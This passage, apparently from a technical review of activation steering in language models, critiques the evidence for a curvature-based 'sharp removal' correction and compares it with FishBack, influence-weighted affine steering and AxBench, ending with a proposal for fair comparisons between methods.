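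They call the 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues the sharp directions, because small steps along them change the loss most abruptly. Their method, sharp removal, subtracts the steering vector's component along these directions. They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours, and three layers per model and behaviour, for a total of 36 conditions. The sharp component held 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the vector left after subtraction had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original.

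They also report that removal cuts the curvature by a median factor of 4. This factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the 16th, which is the largest that remains after removal. It compares the worst cases before and after removal, not the curvature along the original and cleaned vectors. If the sharp component holds 5% of the original vector's squared length and the factor is 4, the curvature along that vector is at most 0.05 + 0.95/4 = 0.29 times the largest eigenvalue, which is close to the limit of 0.25 times for the cleaned vector. The actual curvature may have fallen by much more than the difference between these limits, but the factor of 4 doesn't establish that.

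Azizi and colleagues then steered along the rescaled sharp component alone and report that this reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They count a reversal whenever the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than an opposite token, without comparing this result with the unsteered model. A vector with no effect would therefore count as reversing the behaviour wherever the model already gave the opposite token a higher probability. Random directions had reversal rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so a rate of 53% or 70% does not indicate a harmful direction. The 100% rates for refusal in Llama are harder to dismiss, but interpreting them also requires the unsteered rate.

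Generated text provides better evidence. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. In Mistral, one sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. The original vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but lowered the rate to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. At one layer, reversing the original vector's sign gave a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector, so a wrong sign doesn't fully explain the failure. The gains on sycophancy were much smaller, at 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

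The comparison used the same large multipliers, 3 or 5, for both vectors. In Llama, the original vector moved the next-token distribution about 19 nats from the unsteered one, and sharp removal reduced this by a factor of 3 to 4. Two distributions 19 nats apart have almost nothing in common, so these multipliers were probably far too large for the original vector. With a smaller multiplier, it might have worked as well as the cleaned vector.

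Azizi and colleagues attribute almost all of this divergence to the sharp component, because steering along that component alone produced nearly the same KL. But the component held only 2.6% of the squared length, so rescaling it to the original vector's length makes it about six times as long as it is within that vector. The drop in KL after removing the component is better evidence that it matters.

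The choice of direction mattered too. The refusal direction from the experiment mentioned at the start reached 100% refusal without any correction. Sharp removal raised the ordinary mean-difference vector from 92% to 100% in Qwen and from 86% to 94% in Llama, so using a better linear vector worked at least as well as the geometric correction. Without correction, the ordinary vector scored 92% in Qwen here but only 44% in the main experiment, apparently at the same layer, so the result depends heavily on the test settings.

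FishBack provides a cleaner test by comparing results with and without the metric. The metric reduced side effects, though FishBack's advantage over other methods nearly vanished in the deep layers of the larger models. Together with sharp removal, this supports a modest version of the third premise, that correcting the geometry reduces side effects and sometimes makes a bad vector work.

In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use "curvature" in another sense, to mean the curvature of the training loss as a function of the model's weights. They use it to estimate how much each training example contributes to a concept, then give the more influential examples more weight when fitting an affine steering map. They report better results than earlier maps of this type on reducing toxicity, inducing chosen concepts and increasing truthfulness. The steering map is still affine,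 so the improvement points to poor training examples, more than straight steps, as a source of failure.

### Plain vectors and fair comparisons

A plain steering vector, once computed, requires one addition per token, whereas dual steering and FishBack need new calculations for every prompt. Someone with a plain vector can use the same computation to try several layers and strengths, which addresses two known causes of failure. Sharp removal is the exception among the geometric methods, because it needs a one-time calculation of under two minutes per layer and then takes no more computation than the original vector.

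Plain vectors also need to be compared with methods that don't edit activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on two Gemma-2 models, found that asking for a concept in the prompt steered better than any other method tested, with fine-tuning second. For detecting concepts, simple methods such as the difference of class means did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, weren't competitive on either task. Later geometric work has mostly compared ways of editing activations with each other. All five methods that FishBack was tested against edit activations, as do the vectors that Azizi and colleagues compare, so a method that outperforms them may still steer worse than a good prompt.

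A fair comparison would give every method the same training examples and the same chance to tune its layer and strength, then compare side effects at equal success on the target. It would also report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, because the average effect can be positive even when a third of prompts move the wrong way. Side effects should include any probability that moves to neutral tokens, which FishBack's measure leaves out.

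A method that computes a new direction for each prompt should be compared with both a stored vector and a plain gradient step that also adapts to the prompt. All the methods should get the same computing time, and a simpler method could use its spare time to generate several responses and keep the best.
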